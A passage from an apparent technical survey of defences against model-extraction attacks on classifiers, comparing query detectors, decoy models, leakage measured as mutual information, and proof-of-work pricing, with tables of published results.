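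On CIFAR-10, the two checks together cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy for honest users fell by 1.4 points. The attack's success rate was 55.4% with the first check alone, 41.2% with the second alone, and 61.2% with PRADA. The movement check relies on the order of the queries, so an attacker could weaken it by mixing in unrelated ones.

### Judging the account

A single query often isn't enough to tell an attacker from a customer with an odd photograph, but a run of queries from the same account may be. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, built a detector on this idea and called the resulting defence D-ADD. It works as follows:

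1. For each class, store the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images' features.
2. For each account, keep the features of its last N queries, and group them by the class the real model predicts.
3. For each class in the group, measure how far the account's features are from the training features:

   distance = |μ_train − μ_account|² + tr(Σ_train + Σ_account − 2(Σ_train Σ_account)^½)

4. Average these distances, weighting each class by its share of the N queries. If the result is above a threshold, answer with a random label.

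With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a pickup truck may be indistinguishable to the model from a CIFAR-10 truck, but sixteen consecutive CIFAR-100 photographs will probably be spread around the class centres differently from sixteen honest queries.

An extended version of the defence also moves each query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes the model considers likely. This brings slightly unusual honest images closer to the training data and has little effect on images that are far from every class. The next table compares both versions with a confidence gate. Each threshold lets through 95% of honest queries, and the percentages are the share of attack queries that also get through. (Both papers call this the false positive rate, because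 they count an honest query as a positive.)

| Real model | Honest queries | Attack queries | Confidence gate | D-ADD, first version (N) | D-ADD, extended (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 0.0% (8) | 0.0% (16) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 11.1% (256) | 4.8% (32) |
| Clothing | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 90.6% | 0.0% (8) | 0.0% (16) |
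| CIFAR-10 | Similar classes from another collection | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 1.1% (16) | 5.7% (16) |
| Handwritten digits | Digits from another collection | Clothing | 56.8% | 8.0% (16) | 2.0% (16) |

The last two rows are the most realistic, because few customers own images from the same collection as the training data. In those rows, the confidence gate let through more than half of the attack queries. However, the comparison favours D-ADD, which uses a whole window of queries from an account that is either entirely honest or entirely hostile. A fairer comparison would average the confidence over the same window.

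In these conditions, D-ADD cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy trained on 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The real model's accuracy on test images stayed at 94.3%. An attacker can try to hide by mixing in honest-looking images. In the extended paper's test of this, an attacker spread 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images evenly among the others and got a copy with 27.5% accuracy, well below the 70.5% from training on the 5,000 alone. A short window makes this hiding harder because each genuine image can hide only the few queries near it, but a longer window gives more reliable statistics.

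Model-Guardian, a defence by Yang and colleagues, checks each query for traces of an image generator. Generators build large images from small ones by repeated enlargement, which leaves faint artefacts. To expose them, the detector passes the query through a network trained to recognise fake pictures and computes how the network's output would change with each pixel. Three classifiers then examine the result. Yang and colleagues trained one on images from a data-free attack, one on images from an older type of generator and one on images from a diffusion model, each alongside real photographs. If any of the three flags the query, the system treats it as malicious.

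On single images from seven data-free attacks, the detector caught 94.9% on average and wrongly flagged 4.1% of honest images. When the classifiers worked on the raw pictures, the figures were 72.5% and 8.0%. Given batches of 50 images, it caught 94% of those from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so it might also catch DiMEx, though nobody seems to have tested this. Real photographs contain no generator artefacts, so catching an attacker who sends them would require a different detector. The detector would presumably mistake an honest customer who submits AI-generated pictures for an attacker.

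Most of Model-Guardian's protection came from cutting off the attacker's account. The system does this once an account has sent 50,000 queries, if it has flagged more than half of them. The attackers in the CIFAR-10 test had planned to send 20 million queries, so they got only 0.25% of the answers they expected, and their copies reached 11% to 15%. When Yang and colleagues kept the cut-off but returned honest answers until then, copies from the five attacks they retested still reached only 14% to 19%. The same limit would be far too high for an attacker with photographs, since 50,000 of them produced the 87.1% copy in the D-ADD test.

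### Attacks spread over many accounts

Judging accounts gives attackers a reason to open more of them. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested spreading queries across accounts against the PRADA detector, using a model of handwritten digits. When one account sent all 2,500 attack queries, PRADA caught 46.2% of them with no false alarms. When 400 accounts shared the same queries, sending six or seven each, PRADA caught none because it needs 50 queries from an account before judging it.

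Pooling the traffic from all accounts restored detection, and the detector caught 83.1% of the attack, again without false alarms. But when the attacker added enough ordinary traffic to make up 99% of the pool, 99 out of 100 alarms were false. The detector still caught 99.3% of the attack, and together these figures imply that it was flagging nearly everything. The attacker would have to pay for about 100 times as many queries and have enough ordinary-looking inputs to send, and an attacker with that many inputs may not need the real model at all. But a busy service would have plenty of ordinary traffic anyway, so pooling would be difficult even if the attacker added none.

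Both of the newer defences are weaker against an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Model-Guardian can't resist several accounts working together. The extended D-ADD paper argues that its short window would force an attacker to open thousands of accounts. But D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images to give customers a fair start, which would also help an attacker's first few queries. If each account could send eight queries before the score rose too high, 50,000 queries would take 6,250 accounts. Whether that deters anyone depends on how hard accounts are to open. A free trial that asks only for an email address would offer little protection, much less than one that asks for a verified payment card.

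A detector could also look for accounts that resemble each other. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares how far two accounts' queries lie from typical training images, and treats the accounts as working together if a statistical test finds no significant difference. It reports over 91% accuracy, but with 50,000 queries from each account. With six queries per account, the statistical test would rarely find a significant difference, so the detector would tend to treat unrelated accounts as working together.

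The confidence gate has none of these problems, because it evaluates each query separately, regardless of who sent it. A builder can also combine the two kinds of gate. Diverting a query only when the model's confidence is low and the account looks suspicious spares ordinary customers who occasionally submit an odd photograph, but it lets attackers with many accounts through more easily. Diverting on either signal removes that weakness, but it also diverts every legitimate query that either gate would flag by mistake.

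### A wrong answer or a refusal

On CIFAR-10, the undefended model gets 45 out of 1,000 honest queries wrong. At temperature 1 and a threshold of 95%, the gate diverts 65 of the 1,000 queries, of which the real model would have got about 36 right and 29 wrong. If the decoy answers them, nearly all 65 answers are wrong, and the total number of errors rises from 45 to 80. If the system openly refuses them, only 16 errors remain among the 935 answers it does give, and accuracy on those is about 98%, compared with 95.5% without the gate.

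The decoy also removes a warning. Without the decoy, a customer who got one of the 29 wrong answers could see that the model's confidence was fairly low and check the result. A good decoy's probabilities look like the real model's, so the customer has no reason to check.

Model-Guardian tries to avoid the choice by changing the probabilities without changing their order. It adds the same number r to each of the k probabilities and rescales them to sum to one:

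new p_i = (p_i + r) / (1 + k × r)

With ten classes and r = 0.5, a confidence of 90% becomes 23%, but the top class stays the same. False positives therefore didn't reduce accuracy for customers in the tests, although anyone who relies on the confidence gets a misleading number. The attacker also gets the real model's top class every time, which is most of what a decoy is meant to hide. Used without the detector and cut-off, the method reduced the accuracy of a data-free copy from 88.1% to 53.5%, and an attacker who worked out r could reverse the change exactly.

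A few silent errors may be acceptable in a service that sorts holiday pictures if they help mislead attackers, but they are very hard to justify in one that grades retinal scans. There, the owner should refuse suspicious queries, even though a refusal gives the attacker a hint. An owner with both kinds of customer could openly refuse suspicious queries from customers whose identity and purpose it has verified, and use the decoy only on anonymous accounts. Verified customers could then ask a person to look at the refused cases, and the owner could use their complaints to keep a running count of the gate's false positives. A silent decoy produces few such complaints because its victims seldom find out.

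## Building a decoy that reveals nothing about the real model

When the gate diverts a query, the decoy has to return an answer, and even a wrong answer can reveal a lot about the real model. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested a rival defence called prediction poisoning, which alters the real model's probabilities to mistrain the copy. They strengthened it until customers got no correct answers, yet copies of a digit classifier and a flower classifier still reached close to 50% accuracy, compared with 10% and 6% for guessing. The altered probabilities still followed the original ones closely enough for the copies to learn from them.

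A decoy hides the real model only if its answers are independent of the real model's answers, so that seeing the decoy's answer doesn't help an attacker guess the real one.

### Measuring leakage

Information theory measures dependence of this kind as mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the class the real model would have given and D is the class the decoy gives, then

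leakage = sum over all pairs (y, d) of P(y, d) × log2( P(y, d) / (P(y) × P(d)) )

This is zero only when the two answers are independent. The figures in the next table are a worked example for ten equally likely classes, not results from a published experiment.

| How the decoy answers | Answers that match the real model's | Leakage per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the real class | 100% | 3.32 bits |
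| Renames all ten classes by a fixed scheme | 0% | 3.32 bits |
| Renames nine classes by a fixed scheme and leaves one alone | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| Picks at random from the nine wrong classes | 0% | 0.15 bits |
| Picks at random from all ten classes | 10% | 0 bits |
| Always gives the same class | 10% | 0 bits |

Before seeing an answer, the attacker has log2(10), or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty about the real class. If the decoy relabels classes by a fixed rule, such as calling every cat a truck and every truck a frog, an attacker who knows the rule has no uncertainty left. A random wrong class rules out only one possibility, leaving log2(9), or 3.17 bits, so the answer leaks 0.15 bits.

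The share of matching answers is therefore a poor measure of leakage. With ten classes, a decoy that is always wrong leaks at least 0.15 bits, because every answer rules out a class. An independent decoy leaks nothing, even though it is right one time in ten by chance.

About 22 random wrong answers carry as much information as one real label. But if the decoy picks a new wrong class each time, the attacker can find the real label by repeating a single query. After about 25 repeats, on average, all nine wrong classes will have appeared, and the remaining class is the real answer. The builder can prevent this by computing the wrong class from the query and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer.

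Keeping a relabelling secret doesn't help much. There are only about 3.6 million ways to rearrange ten classes, so the secret is 22 bits long no matter how many queries the decoy answers. An attacker with one labelled photograph of each class could work out the whole relabelling if the gate sent all ten photographs to the decoy.

### A network trained to be wrong

The decoy in Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, is a second neural network g. They train it on the real model's training data with what they call reverse cross-entropy:

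minimise the average of L(1 − g(x), y)

Here y is the correct class and L is the standard cross-entropy loss. For a single correct class, the expression equals −ln(1 − g_y(x)), where g_y(x) is the probability the decoy gives that class. If the decoy gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the loss on that example is 2.30. The loss falls to 0.11 at 10% and to zero at 0%.

The loss does not depend on how the decoy divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. This training only makes the decoy's answers wrong, although Kariyappa and Qureshi describe them as uncorrelated with the real ones. A network that labeled every cat a truck would satisfy the loss perfectly. With ten equally likely classes, a decoy that satisfied it perfectly could leak anywhere from 0.15 to 3.32 bits per answer on in-distribution inputs, and the loss does not favor the lower end.

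As evidence of low correlation, they measured the Hellinger distance between the answers returned to an attacker and the real model's own answers. For two sets of probabilities p and q, this is

H(p, q) = √( ½ × sum over classes of (√p_i − √q_i)² )

This distance runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with no overlap. On a model of handwritten digits, with both defences set to leave customers 92% accuracy, Adaptive Misinformation's answers were further from the real ones than prediction poisoning's were. However, a large distance doesn't show that a decoy's answers are independent of the real model's. If the real answers were fully confident and the decoy swapped each label for a different one by a fixed rule, it would score 1 on every query but still leak everything. An independent decoy would agree with the real model by chance on a tenth of queries and score close to 0 on those.

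The accuracy of the copies is better evidence. In the flower test, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy under Adaptive Misinformation, far less than under prediction poisoning for the same loss of customer accuracy. The decoy's answers were clearly of little use to an attacker who trained on them unchanged. The test didn't cover an attacker who suspected the answers had been relabelled and tried to undo it.

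*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) tried to reduce the harm to customers by letting some real answers through. When its gate classifies a query as out-of-distribution, the system returns random logits with probability p and the real model's answer otherwise. With p at 0.7, customers of a CIFAR-10 model kept 91.8% accuracy, and three data-free attacks produced copies with 22.5% to 27.3% accuracy. Under Adaptive Misinformation, the same attacks produced copies with 13.4% to 22.6% accuracy, but customers got only 77.2%. The comparison can't show which decoy is better, because Adaptive Misinformation reduced customers' accuracy far more.

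MisGUIDE leaks more than a decoy that always returns a random wrong class, because it sometimes returns the real one. With ten classes, the real class comes up 37% of the time and each of the others 7%, so each answer leaks 0.37 bits. The published algorithm makes a new random choice for every query, so an attacker who sends the same image twenty times would expect to see the real class about seven times and each of the others once or twice.

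### One anchor per class

The decoy that Shafran and colleagues built doesn't need a second classifier. In its simplest form, with one anchor point per class, it works like this:

1. For each class, run 5,000 training examples through the real model and keep the logits.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to each class's logits. This is a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, from which the system can draw new logits that resemble the real ones.
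3. Pass the same examples through a general-purpose network (ResNet-34 for images, BERT for text) and average the resulting features for each class. The average is the class's anchor.
4. Choose a permutation π, a rule that exchanges the names of the classes.
5. When a query arrives, compute its features and find the nearest anchor. If the anchor belongs to class i, draw logits from the mixture for class π(i) and return them as probabilities.

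The logits in step 5 depend on the query only through the chosen class. A soft label from this decoy therefore reveals no more about the query than a hard label would, unlike one from Adaptive Misinformation's network, which computes all its probabilities from the input. The mixtures do reveal how the real model tends to spread probability across classes. If it often gives cats a small probability of being dogs, the decoy's answers for "cat" will too. This is a small leak, and an attacker could learn the same thing from a few answers that pass the gate.

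A real network normally gives the same answer when a query is repeated, so drawing new logits each time would expose the decoy. Computing the draw from the query and a secret key also solves this problem, because the same query then always produces the same logits.

The permutation guards against false positives, meaning in-distribution images that fail the gate. A blurred photograph of a cat may get too little confidence to pass, but its features are still likely to be closest to the cat anchor. Without the permutation in step 4, the decoy would return "cat", giving the attacker a correct label for an in-distribution image near one of the real model's boundaries. When Shafran and colleagues compared versions of the decoy, adding a permutation lowered the copies' accuracy more than adding anchors did.

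They write that the permutations ensure no query gets its real class, but they say only that the permutations are sampled. An unrestricted random permutation often leaves a class in place. About 37% of the permutations of ten classes (1,334,961 of 3,628,800) move every class. The other 63% leave at least one class in place, and all the false positives from that class would get correct answers. The builder should keep drawing until every class moves, which takes 2.7 attempts on average.

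A permutation that gives every class a different label protects against an attacker who trusts the labels. But the decoy still depends on the real model, because a single permutation always replaces a given class with the same label. The problem is worst with two classes, where the only such permutation reverses every answer.

### Real boundaries under other names

Anchors computed from the real classes can also put the decoy's boundaries close to the real ones. Suppose a single feature separates cats from dogs, with cats averaging 2 and dogs 6, and the real boundary is at 4.2. If the decoy uses these averages as anchors, its boundary is halfway between them, at 4.0. If the permutation turns cats into trucks and dogs into frogs, queries below 4.0 get "truck" and those above get "frog". A copy trained on these answers learns to separate the animals at almost the same point as the real model,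 and one labelled photograph of each animal would be enough to recover the correct labels.

Something similar seems to have happened in Shafran and colleagues' experiments. When the strictest gate sent nearly every honest CIFAR-10 query to the decoy, only about 2% of the answers were right, whereas independent answers would have been right about 10% of the time. This shortfall alone implies leakage of at least 0.07 bits per answer, and the leakage could be much higher. They tested a version with several anchors per class. This makes the relabelling harder to undo, but every anchor still comes from a real class.

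On MNLI, the decoy's accuracy was about chance level. The general-purpose text features may not separate the three classes well, which would leave the nearest anchor only weakly related to the real class. But chance-level accuracy doesn't prove independence, as the third row of the leakage table shows.

A builder can measure leakage by sending in-distribution test images to both the real model and the decoy, counting how often each pair of classes occurs, and putting the frequencies into the formula. This takes a fairly large sample. With ten classes, random variation would make even an independent decoy appear to leak about 0.06 bits on 1,000 images and about 0.006 bits on 10,000.

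The overall leakage figure can also be too low if the decoy relabels classes differently in different regions. Suppose a two-class decoy keeps the real class names in one half of the input space and swaps them in the other. If honest queries are evenly spread, its answers match the real ones half the time and the measured leakage is zero, but an attacker who finds the dividing line can decode every answer. The builder should calculate leakage separately for each region with its own relabelling.

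One way to avoid tracing the real boundaries is to place the anchors without reference to the real classes, for instance by clustering a mixed collection of unrelated pictures, and to assign each anchor a random class. Each region also needs to hold the real classes in roughly equal proportions, since one region might otherwise contain most of the cats and little else. For an object classifier, dividing images by overall brightness might come close, although a copy would learn such a simple rule quickly. Shafran and colleagues didn't test a design of this kind.

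### Hiding the boundary itself

Some defences try to hide the real model without a separate decoy. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, add noise near the decision boundary, using an idea from differential privacy, a method of publishing data so that it reveals little about any one person. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and any query closer than that to the boundary counts as sensitive. To find out whether a query is sensitive, the system adds and subtracts Δ from each input value in turn and checks whether the predicted class changes. In a two-class model, a sensitive query gets its true answer with probability

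p = ½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. The setting ε limits how much two answers reveal about each other. Given the answers to any two sensitive queries, the odds that their true classes are the same stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 0.01 the true answer comes back 53.5% of the time, and each answer leaks less than 0.004 bits.

The system stores its answers, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query exactly, but can still learn from slightly changed versions of it. A majority vote over the answers to about 540 nearly identical queries on the same side of the boundary would reveal the true class with 95% confidence. Zheng and colleagues' guarantee covers only two answers at a time, although they say that their method protects the boundary however many queries an attacker sends.

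Zheng, Ye and colleagues extended the method to several classes and tested it on more models in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. With small models of tabular data, the defence lowered the agreement between copy and original by up to 12 percentage points. In most of these tests, it changed between a tenth and a fifth of the answers to honest queries. On image classifiers, agreement fell by 1.5 points when the attacker sent random photographs and by 2.7 to 4 points when the attacker searched for the boundary. Up to a tenth of honest answers changed. The owner gets little protection for the number of honest answers changed, because the noise affects customers with ambiguous inputs but leaves unchanged every answer to an unrelated photograph that lies well away from a boundary.

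Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A new model stealing defense based on DNN retraining*, instead move the boundaries away from legitimate examples by retraining the real model with a penalty on its input gradients. Inputs that still lie near a boundary go into an additional class, and the system flips the labels of a few queries. They report better results than leading defences, and the method has the advantage of not assuming how an attacker's queries differ from a customer's. But the new boundaries still classify legitimate inputs correctly, so a copy that learned them would still be a usable product. The retraining may do more to stop an attacker who needs the exact boundary to craft inputs that fool the model.

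### Training the model to be unhelpful on strange inputs

A gate is unnecessary if the real model gives useless answers to out-of-distribution queries. *Protecting DNNs from Theft using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) trains several models for the same task so that they disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, and uses different models to answer different queries. Customers lose little accuracy, because all the models are trained to be right on in-distribution inputs. An attacker who sends unrelated pictures gets inconsistent answers. Georgia Tech (2021) reported that an ensemble of five models lowered the accuracy of copies by up to almost 40%. However, each answer still comes from a model trained for the task, so the answers are not independent of real behaviour.

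Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, train a single model against a stand-in for the attacker's copy. They add two terms to the usual loss:

- On in-distribution data, they compare the training step the stand-in would take if it learned from the true labels with the step it would take if it learned from the model's answers. The first term rewards the model for making these steps point in different directions.
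- On a set of outliers, the second term rewards the model for giving answers close to the stand-in's own current output, so that the stand-in has little to correct.

From the attacker's side, the outlier term comes close to a definition of hiding, because the copy learns nothing from an answer that matches what it already predicts. But the training achieves this only for one stand-in, and the attacker's actual network may predict something else. On CIFAR-10, the outlier term alone reduced the copy's accuracy only from 79.6% to 78.4%. The in-distribution term alone reduced it to 75.2%, and both together reduced it to 69.5%.

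Guo and colleagues also retested earlier defences, each set so that it reduced accuracy for customers by less than two points. The attacker sent 50,000 images from other collections and trained one copy on the probabilities and another on only the top classes. The table shows the better copy in each case, because an attacker who receives probabilities can always discard them.

| Defence | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
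|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.6% | 79.6% | 50.9% |
| Prediction poisoning | 99.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 98.6% | 20.8% | 75.3% | 24.1% |
| Ensemble of diverse models | 98.9% | 21.4% | 72.3% | 43.8% |
| Isolation and Induction | 95.9% | 20.1% | 69.5% | 22.0% |
| Isolation and Induction with Adaptive Misinformation | 94.1% | 15.0% | 65.8% | 12.5% |

Isolation and Induction looks weaker on CIFAR-100 when judged by the better copy, which was trained on top classes and reached 22.0%. The copy trained on probabilities reached only 9.7%, which alone would suggest near-perfect hiding. The defence had put much of its misinformation into the probabilities, which an attacker could ignore.

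None of the defences did much to protect the digit classifier. The attacker queried it with images of handwritten letters, which look a lot like digits, so the defences probably treated many of them as ordinary queries. The decoys did even worse against Jacobian-based augmentation, which starts from real training images. On digits, that attack produced a copy with 73.0% accuracy from the undefended model and 81.2% from the one with Adaptive Misinformation. The increase may be random variation between runs, but there is no sign that the decoy helped.

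Isolation and Induction adds no work when the model answers a query, while the other defences took 2 to 25 times as long in Guo and colleagues' tests. Adaptive Misinformation runs two networks on every query, which roughly doubles the computation. Shafran and colleagues' decoy needs less computation because it computes features only for the queries that the gate diverts, but those answers take longer to arrive. An attacker could use the delay to identify the decoy's answers, so the builder should make every response take equally long.

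## Building a decoy that uses up the attacker's queries and capacity

The one-line model of Shafran and colleagues shows how fake boundaries add to the attacker's costs.

### Counting the unknowns

Without a decoy, the attacker has one unknown to find, the slope α, and needs two data points. Shafran and colleagues add a false line in each outer region, where x is below 20 or above 80. Each false line has its own slope and intercept, so the two lines add four unknowns. The attacker now has five unknowns and needs at least six points. With two false lines in each outer region, the attacker has nine unknowns and needs at least ten points.

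The extra point in each count makes sense for an attacker who receives soft labels and also has to solve for w, the sharpness of the boundary. The counts are minimums because they assume the points are spread correctly among the lines. An attacker who doesn't know where one line ends and the next begins needs more. Still, each false line adds only two points to the minimum.

The example depends on the attacker not knowing which region matters. An attacker who knows that customers' queries fall between 20 and 80 can query two points there and ignore the false lines. Even one who picks x at random between 0 and 100 lands in that region 60% of the time.

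Blind guessing works much worse on images, which have thousands of input values. If a random input has a 90% chance of looking ordinary on each of 100 independent features, its chance of looking ordinary on all of them is 0.003%. With the CIFAR-10 gate setting that let through only 0.00001% of random images, an attacker who sent 20 million of them would get about two answers from the real model. Data-free extraction can do better, and an attacker with a few real photographs can do better still.

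### Five anchors per class

The one-anchor decoy gives the same false label to every query near the cat anchor. The full version has five anchors per class, which changes three steps:

1. Sort the features of each class's 5,000 training examples into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around shared averages. The centre of each cluster becomes an anchor, so ten classes have 50 anchors.
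2. Draw five permutations, π1 to π5, and pair the j-th anchor of every class with πj.
3. If a query is nearest to the j-th anchor of class i, draw its logits from the mixture for class πj(i).

Suppose one cat anchor represents close-ups of faces and another represents cats seen from a distance. The first permutation relabels cats as trucks, and the second relabels them as frogs. Two diverted cat pictures can then get different labels, with a boundary between them where the real model has none. If the second permutation also relabels dogs as trucks, some cats and dogs share the label "truck", and the boundary between them disappears.

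Random permutations sometimes give a class the same label. If each permutation moves every class, any two give cats the same label one time in nine, and a class's five anchors have about four different labels on average. The builder can guarantee five different labels by choosing permutations that never agree on any class, but this requires at least six classes. With three classes, as in MNLI, only two permutations move every class, so a class's five anchors can have at most two labels. With two classes, all five anchors must have the same label unless some keep the real one.

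The position of the anchors matters too. When Shafran and colleagues sent photographs of house numbers to their CIFAR-10 hybrid, the decoy's labels were heavily biased towards one class. Most of the photographs were probably closest to the same one or two anchors, so the attacker's queries would rarely have crossed a fake boundary. Anchors clustered from unrelated pictures, already suggested as a way to reduce leakage, should also put more boundaries where such queries land. A builder can check this by sending the decoy several sets of queries that an attacker is likely to use and counting how often it returns each label.

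### How complex a fake boundary can be

Shafran and colleagues warn that a decoy's boundaries can be too complex to work. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce the error on the training examples. The researchers argue that a network trained this way learns the smoothest boundaries first and learns less smooth ones only if it has capacity left. A copy would then not learn fake boundaries that were more complex than the real task, so they designed the decoy's boundaries to be about as smooth as the real ones.

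The theory they cite supports only part of this. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied how many examples gradient descent needs to find one unknown direction in a space of N dimensions. This number depends on the "information exponent" k, which measures how faint the signal is at a random starting point. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it is about N when k is 1, N log N when k is 2, and N^(k−1) when k is 3 or more. In 1,000 dimensions, that comes to about 1,000, 6,900 and a million examples for k = 1, 2 and 3. Some patterns therefore take far more data than others, but these theorems concern a single pattern and don't cover two tasks competing for limited capacity.

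In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) analysed two-layer networks learning tasks where the correct answer depends on only k of the input's d directions. They proved that training turns the first layer towards those k directions, and that after T examples the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks in proportion to √(kd/T). If fake boundaries doubled k, the same guarantee would take twice as many examples. This supports the idea of wasting queries more than the idea of a ceiling. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues say that the line of research that followed the third work cited, by Soudry and others, mainly covers linear models and unrealistically wide networks.

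More recent papers agree that networks tend to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that they learn differences between class averages first, then how features vary together, and subtler statistics later. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which either of two features could separate the classes, one with a single cut and the other with alternating bands. The networks relied on the feature that needed only a single cut, even when it left a narrower margin between the classes.

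In that experiment, a network could ignore the complex feature and still get the labels right because the simple one predicted them too. But if a decoy hides the real model well, the real task doesn't predict the decoy's false labels, so a copy trained on its answers must either learn the fake boundaries or keep getting those examples wrong.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate which will happen by treating learning as compression. The learner must describe its rule once, and then every label the rule fails to predict, so a more complex rule is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on labels than it adds to the rule's description. Suppose a decoy's boundaries take 50,000 bits to describe. With ten equally likely classes, each unexplained label takes 3.32 bits, so learning the boundaries becomes worthwhile after about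 15,000 diverted answers. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicted. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a similar threshold in language models of limited capacity, which began to learn fact-dense material only when its share of the training data, or the model's size, was large enough.

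If this account is right, the ceiling depends on how many false answers the attacker collects, and the real task has no priority. An attacker without prior knowledge may receive almost only decoy answers, and a copy with too little capacity would then use it on the false task first. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which often happen to be simple in natural data.

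A builder can still make the decoy's boundaries too hard to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research that used the strong simplicity bias of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to construct datasets that transformers fail to learn from when the data is noisy. The false answers would still use up queries, but the copy would store little of the false task. The complexity of two tasks is also hard to compare in advance. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers use several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent. The builder can instead train copies on different numbers of decoy answers and measure how well they predict the decoy's answers to new queries.

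### Whether learning the false task hurts the copy

Shafran and colleagues ran a test of this kind with an attacker who combined some CIFAR-10 images with house numbers. They measured how often the copy agreed with the hybrid, separately for queries that the real model answered and queries that the decoy answered. The copy agreed with the decoy more often than the 10% expected from guessing. They concluded that the copy had wasted capacity on learning the false task.

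The 10% baseline is too low if the decoy favours one class, as it did for house numbers. If 60% of the decoy's answers were the same class, a copy that always guessed that class would agree with it 60% of the time without learning any boundary. The copy's agreement rate should instead be compared with the share of the decoy's most common answer.

Even if the copy did learn the boundaries, it may have had spare capacity. In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues used real models with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that size made little difference to how easily an attacker could copy them. They attribute this to all three being "incredibly over-parameterized". A copy of similar size could probably learn both tasks. A builder could test whether capacity matters by training small and large copies on the same answers and checking whether the decoy lowers the small ones' accuracy more.

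Some false training data may even help the attacker. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on partly mislabelled data and added unrelated images with random labels that changed during training. The added images used up spare capacity without interfering with the correctly labelled data, and the classifiers became more resistant to the original mislabelling. A decoy's labels are fixed and follow a pattern, so an attacker might not get the same benefit.

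The accuracy of the copies is better evidence of harm. In some of Shafran and colleagues' tests, an attacker who added out-of-distribution queries got a worse copy than one who used only in-distribution data. The false answers must have done some damage in those cases, though not necessarily by using up capacity. The gate may also have diverted some of the attacker's in-distribution images, in which case the copy trained on wrong labels for them.

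An attacker can lose three separate resources to a decoy, and the experiments measured none of the losses directly:

| Resource | How a decoy could use it up | What Shafran and colleagues measured | What would measure the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The attacker pays for answers that don't help with the real task | The copy's accuracy after a fixed number of queries | The number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy, with and without the decoy |
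| Model capacity | The copy stores fake boundaries | Agreement with the decoy | The accuracy lost by copies of different sizes |
| Computing time | The copy trains on more examples, or learns more slowly | Training speed without the decoy only | Training time to reach a given accuracy, with and without the decoy |

The attacker's largest loss is probably the wasted queries. The attacker pays a fee for each diverted answer even if the copy has plenty of capacity, and the owner can calculate that cost from the price list.

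### Raising the cost with puzzles or prices

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* uses puzzles that also make copying require more computation, without giving anyone a false answer. The service sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending for it so that the hash of the whole string (a fixed-length number computed from it) starts with k zero bits. Finding one takes 2^k attempts on average, but the service can check it with a single calculation.

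To set the difficulty, the service trains many models on separate parts of its data and checks how far they agree on each query. A query that divides them has a high privacy cost. The service adds up each account's costs and finds the difference x between this total and what an honest account would typically reach after the same number of queries. The time the next puzzle should take grows as

1.0075^x

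so it doubles for every 93 units of difference. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a customer whose queries are unusually easy also gets harder puzzles. Simply counting queries wouldn't work, because an attacker with unrelated photographs can train a good copy with no more queries than an honest customer sends.

The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 model. The accuracy in the first row is for a copy trained on an honest user's answers.

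| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with in-distribution images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 photographs | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Data-free extraction | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The attacker with in-distribution images made the best copy and waited only 31 seconds longer, so proof of work misses the same attackers as a decoy does. This copy was so much better than the honest user's partly because the training method also used 8,000 unlabelled images.

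The delays in the other two rows cost the attacker less than their length suggests. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, 24 hours of puzzles cost $1.20. For data-free extraction, the extra month costs about $37, compared with $2,000 in fees at Amazon's old price.

Faster software would reduce the delay further. The paper's timings imply a speed of roughly half a million attempts per second. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) assumes the same speed for a web browser but 50 million per second for a program written to run directly on the processor. At that speed, the attacker with photographs would finish the puzzles in about 14 minutes.

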